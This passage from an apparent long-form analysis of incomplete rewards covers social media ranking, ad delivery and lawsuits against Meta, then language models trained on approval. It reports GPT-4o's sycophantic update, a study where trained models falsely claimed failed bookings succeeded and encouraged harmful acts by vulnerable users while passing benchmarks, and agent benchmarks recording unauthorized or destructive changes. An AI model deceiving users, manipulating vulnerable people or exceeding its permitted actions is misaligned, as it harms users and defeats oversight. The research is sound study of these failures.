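The third result concerns rewards that include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. The harm such a reward can do depends on the worst state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the four-attribute feed, if the reward counts revenue and quality three times as heavily as diversity and well-being, maximization ends at a true value of 17.9, up from 16 at the start. If it counts them ten times as heavily, the true value falls to 15.5. The break-even ratio is seven to one, so adding a missing attribute helps only if its weight is roughly right.

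Cross and colleagues prove that such rewards exist, but say they have not shown that training is likely to produce one. They call the reward with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural rewards would be well aligned under a strict test. Estimating the danger would require knowing which mistakes training tends to make.

### When the damage does not follow

The swap argument depends on competition between the rewarded and neglected attributes. If a vase stands in another room, breaking it doesn't help a robot deliver a box, so the reward gives the robot no incentive to go near it. The reward gives it no incentive to be careful either, so accidents remain possible. Even when the attributes compete, maximizing the reward isn't always harmful. Neth describes a world in which gaining one unit of the rewarded attribute requires giving up one unit of the neglected one,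 but is worth twice as much. Maximizing the reward still reduces the neglected attribute to its minimum, but the result is the best possible state.

Some mistakes in a reward are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all behaviour correctly. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on using an imperfect reward to choose among a model's outputs. Depending on the conditions, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An incomplete or mistaken reward therefore doesn't necessarily produce the feed's pattern of early gains and late losses.

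Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about where maximization ends, not how long it takes to get there. A weak optimizer might never get past the early gains. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set out conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe and only a very capable system causes a catastrophe. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In the feed example, the right amount is whatever takes the reward to 10, but the designers would need information about diversity and well-being to know that.

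Neth's main criticism is that Theorem 2 guarantees damage only if the floor is low enough, and the theorem doesn't show that real floors are. In the example of happiness and beauty with a floor of 0, maximizing happiness always ends at a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each, but a gain for one that starts with 2 of each. The theorem's condition also excludes any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete reward can do harm there too.

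Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some neglected attribute is now above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximization ends in a worse state than the present one, and the condition doesn't require losses to be unlimited. Neth finds it plausible because the present state of the world is usually at least somewhat balanced. The condition is sufficient for damage but not necessary. The feed violates it, since a feed with no diversity could reach a true value of 17.3, above the present 16, if the other three attributes shared the budget equally. Maximization still lowers the feed's true value from 16 to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero.

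## Evidence from social media feeds and advertising

Testing whether a real feed behaves like the four-attribute one requires measuring an outcome that the reward leaves out and comparing the feed with another that differs only in how it orders posts. Few studies do both. Many compare people who use an app with people who have given it up, which tests the effect of using the app, not of how it ranks posts. Users can also see hostile posts under any ranking, because accounts they follow wrote them. Harm from using the app or from the posts themselves still matters, but a better reward for the ranking system might not reduce it.

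### Facebook's change of reward in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that the new score gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. Four substantial comments therefore added more to a post's score than a hundred likes, and they added the same amount whether the commenters were congratulating the author or fighting.

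Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. Staff also recorded a complaint from a political party in Poland, which estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. The party's estimate had no comparison group. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In 2021 Facebook said it would give predicted comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts.

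Facebook was trying to fix an incomplete reward. Watch time and clicks did not capture social connection, so it tried to add that to the reward. It measured connection by counting comments, which gave a high score to arguments between strangers.

### The audit of Twitter

A much better controlled study came five years later. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 with 806 American users. At about that time, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it or staying on it for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each participant and hid them from the participant at first. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets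 from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

Both sets come from the same person at the same time, so the differences between them are due to ranking and not to how much the person uses Twitter. The hypotheses were registered in advance. Effects are measured in standard deviations, based on how much the chronological tweets varied. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 standard deviations moves something from the middle to about the 68th percentile, and a rise of 0.17 moves it to about the 57th.

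| Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Labels of the tweets from GPT-4, a language model, gave broadly the same results.

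The last row of the table is the most relevant to hidden harms. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those a chronological feed would have shown them. An overall satisfaction score would not have shown the problem with political tweets, because the average was positive.

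Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back, and people presumably return to things that make them feel good. Readers did report more happiness (0.12), but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, so testing for retention had not removed the anger.

The audit has limits. The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole, and more of them were Democrats. They rated every tweet, whereas a normal user scrolls past most of them. Comparing the algorithm's feed with the chronological list may also understate the algorithm's effect, because people choose whom to follow partly from what the algorithm has shown them, and the list also includes tweets by writers who have learned what gets promoted. The study recorded reactions to single tweets, so it doesn't show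 whether the bad feeling lasted beyond the survey.

### Feeds during the 2020 election

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram looked for lasting effects and found very little. Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved a random sample of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. After three months, their polarization and other main political attitudes had not changed significantly. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the amount of political news they saw, but the researchers again detected no effect on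 their beliefs or opinions.

These were large randomized trials, and they deserve at least as much weight as the Twitter audit on whether ranking changes people's views. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a tweet can briefly make a reader think worse of the other party and have no effect a month later. People's politics are also hard to shift three months before a presidential election. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the ranked feed in the comparison may have been milder than usual.

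Milli and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. When an experiment moves one user to a chronological feed, politicians and publishers still write for the ranked one. If the Polish party was right about its own posts, the ranking did some of its damage by changing what people wrote, and users in both arms of the experiment read those posts. Only an experiment that changed the ranking for a whole community could detect that damage. The TikTok survey of college students faced a similar problem, because the value of an account to one student depended on whether everyone else had one.

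The evidence on political attitudes supports an immediate effect of ranking on what people see and feel, but does not show an effect on what they believe some weeks later. There is almost no evidence on how ranking affects the wider supply of content.

### Instagram and young users in court

The largest current dispute about hidden harms from social media feeds concerns children. Individuals, school districts and governments have filed thousands of lawsuits in the US alleging that social media companies knowingly set out to addict children. In *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Ortutay and Chan (2026) report the testimony of Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta. Béjar said that Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this was bad for their mental well-being.

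Meta still reports its progress to investors in similar terms. In July 2026 it told them that its biggest update so far to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026). That increase is tiny for one user but adds up to a great many sessions across the whole app. Meta also pointed to a rise in reshares, which TechSpot took as a sign that users were getting more of what they wanted. The evidence from Twitter suggests that this inference is safer for some topics than for others.

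American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers in the first trial concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) had already noted that the cases were aimed at design and marketing decisions more than at alarming posts. But endless scrolling is separate from ranking, since a chronological feed can scroll forever too. A jury can also find a company negligent without deciding how much of the harm would remain under a different ranking.

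That first trial ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said that she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July, and Google said that YouTube would too. According to ABC News, a Meta spokesperson called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and said that nobody can trace it to one app.

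A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict as well. In August a New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026). (A much larger New Mexico penalty, of $25 billion in October, concerns privacy and hate speech.)

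In the biggest case, four states representing a larger group went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland in August 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public. In the trial's second week, before a verdict, the two sides announced a settlement, subject to the judge's approval. Meta continued to deny the allegations.

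Under the settlement described in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026), Meta would pay $17 billion over ten years, or less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. Meta would stop sending them notifications at night and during school hours by default, and would hide the number of likes on their posts. It would also offer them a feed without personalized ranking and give an independent auditor wide access to its information.

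Most of these terms limit use. Only the last feed option deals with ranking, and it depends on young users choosing it. In an internal document shown to the Oakland jury, Meta staff called the company's mostly opt-in approach to safety ineffective (MLex, 2026). They had kept the tools optional partly to "minimize harm to the ecosystem", which presumably means harm to usage. Some people who try the plain feed will also dislike it. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Larry Magid, a safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, switched to a chronological Facebook feed, found it boring and went back. He still thinks that algorithms changed the nature of social media, and would like recommendations to be less aggressive and to rely more on the friends and interests a person has chosen.

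The auditor may matter more than the financial penalty. The penalty makes the company pay for past harm, but the ranking system will keep learning only from clicks and viewing time unless someone measures the harm and feeds those measurements back into its training.

Individual teenagers' cases continue. Meta settled with one of two teenagers whose claims were about to go to trial in Los Angeles, then settled with the other a few days later, on October 30, 2026. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the trial was expected to go ahead against only Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Several earlier test cases also ended in settlements or withdrawals, so juries have examined little of this evidence in full.

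### Research that Meta stopped

The court documents raise the possibility that a company might choose not to measure a harm it could measure. That is less innocent than the vase thought experiment, in which nobody reports the breakage because no sensor exists.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes filings about a study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to internal documents, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and said internally that media coverage of the company had tainted the result. They also quote a staff researcher who said the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta has said that it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

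Both positions have merit. People who give up an app know they have done so, and may report feeling better only because they have read that the app is bad for them. This standard weakness of such studies is a good reason to run a better one but a poor reason to stop. Even a perfect version of the experiment could not have shown whether the ranking was to blame, because it compares using Facebook with not using it.

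More documents came out in October 2026, after the judge rejected Meta's claim that they were confidential communications with lawyers. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) describes researchers frustrated that the company's lawyers were blocking such studies. One researcher asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only social support and positive outcomes. O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, is a committed critic of the industry and has published research comparing its methods with those of tobacco companies, so her selection of passages is not neutral.

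According to another passage on O'Connor's list, Meta staff planned to work with the US National Academies of Sciences on an assessment of social media and youth mental health. If they could not influence it enough, they would turn to another group and make sure that evaluations of product features were excluded. Those evaluations could show which part of the app, such as its ranking, does the damage. Without them, researchers can only compare using the app with not using it, and any difference can always be attributed to something else in a teenager's life.

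The same documents set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for the decline in young people's mental health. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Haidt's academic critics were working for Meta. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, quotes two people who came under suspicion, the psychologist Candice Odgers and the statistician Andrew Gelman. Odgers says Meta never approached her to shape what she says in public, and Gelman says nobody at the company ever contacted him about Haidt. Heer thinks Meta may have tried to sway opinion and that Haidt's research may still be weaker than its supporters believe.

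### Do the apps harm most adolescents?

Some of Haidt's opponents have studied teenagers for decades. The researcher danah boyd writes in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026) that teenagers taught her he was wrong, and that many scholars who disagree with him knew nothing of Meta's plans. Nowak (2026) writes in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* that there is no clear evidence that social media apps harm most adolescents, and that researchers are only beginning to understand the apps' mix of harms and benefits.

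The best experiments on social media use were done on adults and found small average effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041. Either change would move a person from the middle of a bell curve to about the 52nd percentile.

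An average of this size can describe very different situations. The average harm is 0.05 standard deviations if every user feels slightly worse, by that amount, but also if 5% of users suffer a full standard deviation of harm and everyone else is unaffected. The second case would be serious for millions of people, even though the app did not harm most of its users. Much of the dispute seems to come from this. The two sides could both be right, since the plaintiffs in court are individuals who say they were badly hurt, while the sceptics are mostly talking about the typical teenager.

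Australia may soon provide better evidence on the effects of using social media. Since December 10, 2025, social media companies there have faced fines if they fail to stop children under 16 from having accounts, and the Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the government to evaluate the effects. The ban removes the whole product, including messages from friends and grandparents. If teenagers do better without it, that will be a reason to keep children off these apps, but researchers still won't know whether a feed trained on a different reward would have helped them as much.

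### Who gets to see a job advert

Studies of advertising separate the effects of optimization from other causes more clearly than studies of social media feeds do, because an outsider can pay for an advert, hold everything else fixed and count who sees it. The reward is a cheap view or a likely click, and the harm is to people who would have wanted to see the advert but never did.

In a field test published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. They asked for it to reach men and women alike, but more than 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely to click as men, so lack of interest couldn't explain the gap. The gap arose because many advertisers want to reach young women, which makes it more expensive to show them adverts.

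Suppose 1,000 views of an advert are for sale, half of them by men and half by women. Of the men's views, 400 cost 1 cent each and 100 cost 2 cents. Of the women's, 200 cost 1 cent and 300 cost 2 cents. With a budget of $6, a system that buys the cheapest views gets 600 of them, and two thirds are by men. With $14 it can buy all 1,000, and the split is even. The imbalance at the smaller budget comes from the difference in prices, since nobody in this example wants to exclude women and the system has no information about anyone's sex.

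Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found the same pattern on Facebook. They ran identical adverts for the same target audience and changed only the budget. More than 55% of viewers were men when the budget was very low, and fewer than 45% were men when it was high.

They also tested a second mechanism, relevance. Facebook's auctions also favoured adverts that the company predicted a user would find relevant, so the highest bidder did not always win. With the same targeting and bids, they found that an advert about bodybuilding could reach an audience more than 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience more than 90% female. Changing the picture while keeping the headline and text the same was enough to change who saw the advert.

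One experiment ruled out users' own reactions as the cause of the skew. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square, but the image data remained in the file. Facebook still delivered the two kinds of advert to significantly different audiences. Since no human could tell them apart, the difference must have come from an automated prediction based on the image.

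The researchers ran some adverts for real jobs and asked Facebook to optimize them for clicks. In the most extreme cases, an advert for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and one for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black, even though all three had the same targeting. Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers worked it out by building their target audiences from public voter records, which do. The audiences for housing adverts with identical targeting and budgets ranged from about half Black to nearly three quarters Black.

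Ali and colleagues ran a few dozen campaigns costing about $8,500 in total, and they say they can't estimate how skewed job and housing adverts are in general. The skew might not be a harm if men really are more interested in lumber jobs, since sending them the advert would save everyone's time. Click data can't show whether they are, because a woman who never sees the advert can't click on it or ignore it. The system never tests its prediction about her, and its log looks the same whether or not she would have applied. US law has long treated jobs, housing and credit differently from cosmetics for this kind of reason.

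### The correction for housing adverts

When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. In June 2022, Meta settled a related case with the Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivered housing adverts.

Meta launched the resulting Variance Reduction System in January 2023. While a housing advert is running, the system compares the people who have seen it so far with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach. It takes each user's sex from their profile and estimates the racial mix statistically. If a group is underrepresented among the viewers, the system adjusts the bids to narrow the gap, which Meta trained it to do with reinforcement learning. The settlement required the gap to be at most 10% by the end of 2023 for about 92% of housing adverts when measured by sex,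 and for 81% when measured by estimated race. Meta later extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

This is close to the textbook arrangement of a reward with a separate limit on harm, and it became possible once somebody had measured the harm. Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside and found that it reduces the gap but makes each person more expensive to reach, so the same budget buys a smaller audience. The same happens in the example with 1,000 views, where an even split of 600 views costs $7 instead of $6, and an advertiser who has only $6 gets about 533 views. Imana and colleagues object that the settlement let Meta pass this cost on to advertisers. They also object that it counted views rather than people, so a platform could meet its targets by showing an advert repeatedly to the same few users.

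### Revenue from scam adverts

Meta's staff could see fraudulent adverts quite well, whereas skewed delivery was hard to see in the company's ordinary statistics. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Staff also estimated that users saw some 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta can earn the same revenue from a successful scam as from an honest sale, and the victim's loss does not appear in its accounts.

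Most of the harm from scam adverts comes from the adverts themselves, since fraudsters would place them under any delivery system, but optimization adds to it. Reuters reported that users who clicked on a scam advert were likely to see more of them, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest. The people most easily deceived would then see the most scam adverts.

According to the same documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspicious advertisers more. In principle this resembles the price λ on a measured cost, and it should make scams win fewer auctions. It works less well as a penalty for harm if the fraudster can afford to pay, because the payment goes to Meta and the victim still loses the money. In the first half of 2025, managers had also told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers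 not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. This reverses the usual safety constraint, because the team could reduce harm only as long as the lost revenue stayed under a limit.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He called the 10% figure a rough estimate that included many legitimate adverts, and said the true number was lower, but did not give it. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over the previous 18 months. This drop is encouraging, but it does not directly measure how much money users lost, because reports depend on people noticing the fraud and bothering to tell Meta.

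## Evidence from language models trained on approval or task success

A chat model can earn reward when people approve of its answers, and a software agent can earn it by passing a test that checks whether a task is finished. Neither reward necessarily reflects harm. Researchers can train a language model themselves with a reward that leaves something out and compare the result with the same model before training, whereas outsiders who study a social media feed mostly have to compare rankings that a company already uses.

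### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

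A signal can lose its influence in this way without anyone removing it. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they carry two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

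Several checks missed the problem. OpenAI's standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers had said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because it did well with users in a small randomized trial. User approval, which was already part of the reward, was therefore also the deciding evidence at launch.

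By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The later account added that OpenAI would make sycophancy tests part of its launch process, and that behavioural problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good.

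OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report repeating the training without the thumbs signal, so other parts of the update may have mattered as much.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of ratings much better. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the badly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated the conversations, ratings and training until ratings stopped rising.

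In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether they should travel at all, or acted as if it had never tried to book anything. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for agreeing. After training, the chatbot encouraged them. The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training. Before training, the model had behaved acceptably in almost every case, which is good evidence that optimizing the ratings caused the change.

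Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy experiment again with a user population in which only a few would. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to those users and to treat everyone else properly. The same thing happened when the background information didn't describe anyone as gullible.

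Harmful advice targeted at a small group of users is hard to catch. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice at 0.8 on average and harmful advice at 0.1, while the other 2% rate good advice at 0.3 and harmful advice at 0.9. Giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 0.790, and giving everyone harmful advice earns 0.116. Giving each group the advice it prefers earns 0.802. A randomized trial comparing this targeted model with one that gives everyone good advice would show a slight improvement in approval, and 98% of users would have no reason to complain.

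Standard tests often missed the harmful behavior. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so checking only whether its stated motives were kind would have revealed little wrong. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, so this habit came from the training on answers.

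The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, but scores on public benchmarks improved, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped giving false confirmations and instead steered users away from booking, a less obvious way to earn good ratings that the filter was worse at recognizing.

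No real users took part. The researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable. In one setting, users who take up a harmful activity enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They found similar effects in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small. The experiments show what training on ratings can do if some users reward bad advice, but not how many people reward it.

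### Conversations that users rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about real ratings in *Who's in Charge?*, which studies conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single conversation seldom shows whether any of this has happened, so the main measure is disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation could plausibly lead to disempowerment.

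Another copy of Claude rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for this potential, after a filter removed purely technical ones. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common on some topics, reaching about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

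Users mostly asked for the kind of response they received. Some asked whether a partner was manipulative, and the model gave a confident verdict based only on the user's description. Others asked for the exact words to send to a former partner. The model most often distorted beliefs by agreeing emphatically with something the user already suspected, and it rarely invented things outright.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs. Some users who had sent messages written by the model regretted it at once, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Users who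 appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with the regretted message, because the sender finds out that it was a mistake. It would help much less with a user who has become convinced that colleagues are spying on them, because that person may be satisfied for years.

The ratings have weaknesses as evidence. Few users rate anything, and those who do may not be representative. Each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People looking for reassurance may also give high ratings whatever they are told.

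Anthropic doesn't train directly on the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this analysis, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which learns to predict the answers people prefer and then supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger groups of answers. The share of disempowering answers among those picked should have risen with group size if the model tended to score them higher, and fallen if it tended to score them lower, but it changed little. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that training on this reward would neither have made the problem much worse nor fixed it.

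The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose during the year. The researchers can't tell whether the cause was new models, users becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot, or a change in who leaves ratings. Their study shows that approval can miss these harms, but it can't determine whether training on approval produced them.

### Agents that finish the task and cause damage

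Harm by a software agent is easier to define because it often leaves a trace in a file or log. Three benchmarks from 2026 use such traces in different ways.

VeriHarm-Bench, the source of the merging task in which an agent empties a file, inspects the state of the computer after the agent finishes. Chen and colleagues started with 200 harmless scripting tasks that already had tests for success. For each task, a language model reworded the request slightly, by leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a hidden test for one particular harm. An agent then attempted the task. If it passed the original test and also triggered the harm test, the task became a candidate. Otherwise, the language model could try again, up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the researchers kept the 150 that other models judged best.

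They then tried the tasks on four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark.

| Agent | Task done | Task done, with the harm | Task done, without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

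The agent that completed the most tasks also did the most harm, so a ranking by task success would have put it first. Claude Opus 5 did much less harm than Claude Opus 4.8, with almost no change in task success. The difference between the two GPT models is within the margin of error.

Every task is in the benchmark because it had already led a weaker agent into the harm, so the 58% rate does not measure how often coding agents do damage in their work generally. It does show that the same requests often lead stronger agents into the harm too. Human reviewers looked at 25 of the 150 tasks and found 84% of them valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly. If that proportion holds for the whole set, and if every run on an invalid task was counted as harmful, the agents would still have done real harm in about 42% of all runs.

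The harms vary widely in severity. Some agents deleted data, while others made files writable by every user of the machine because the request mentioned avoiding access problems for teammates. The benchmark counts each as one harm. It also checks for only one harm per task and misses anything an agent does and then undoes.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists what the agent *may* do. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of authorized changes, and a program checks every change the agent made and counts any outside the set as collateral damage. For instance, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, adding a comment to the linked support ticket is a violation. This method has an advantage over testing for one particular outcome because nobody has to think of the harm in advance.

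However, an unauthorized change need not be harmful, and some users would be glad of the extra comment. In the terms used for the robot and its vase, SABench measures side effects but not how bad each one is. Three people reviewed a sample of the flagged changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 of them and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

Eleven models each attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorized change. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the organization. Models with nearly equal success rates made unauthorized changes at very different rates. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of its runs and made unauthorized changes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% and made unauthorized changes in 23.9%.

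Among runs counted as reaching the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. However, this figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, which have no goal to check, so the program counts every attempt at them as a success. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1%. That is a better estimate of how often a model completes its assigned task and also makes an unauthorized change, at least on tasks designed to elicit such changes.

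*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with several predefined traps. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder that contains obvious rubbish, some project files and an old file with the only copy of the company's passwords. A program records each command and compares the folder before and after. Deleting the password file triggers a trap, even though the folder is now tidy. Reading private files without authorization can also trigger a trap, and a check of the final state would miss it.

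The program caught every violation that a human reviewer found in a sample of 50 runs. About a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all of them in one type of scenario.

### Training, missing information or permission

These benchmarks tested finished products rather than models trained for the experiment. The products' makers use many kinds of training, so a high rate of harm doesn't show that rewarding task success caused it. The harm could also have occurred because the agent lacked information about what the user wanted or had permission to do too much.

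Missing information in a request affects how models act. On SABench, models made changes in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, where the request could refer to more than one item. They made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues create their harmful cases largely by making requests vaguer.

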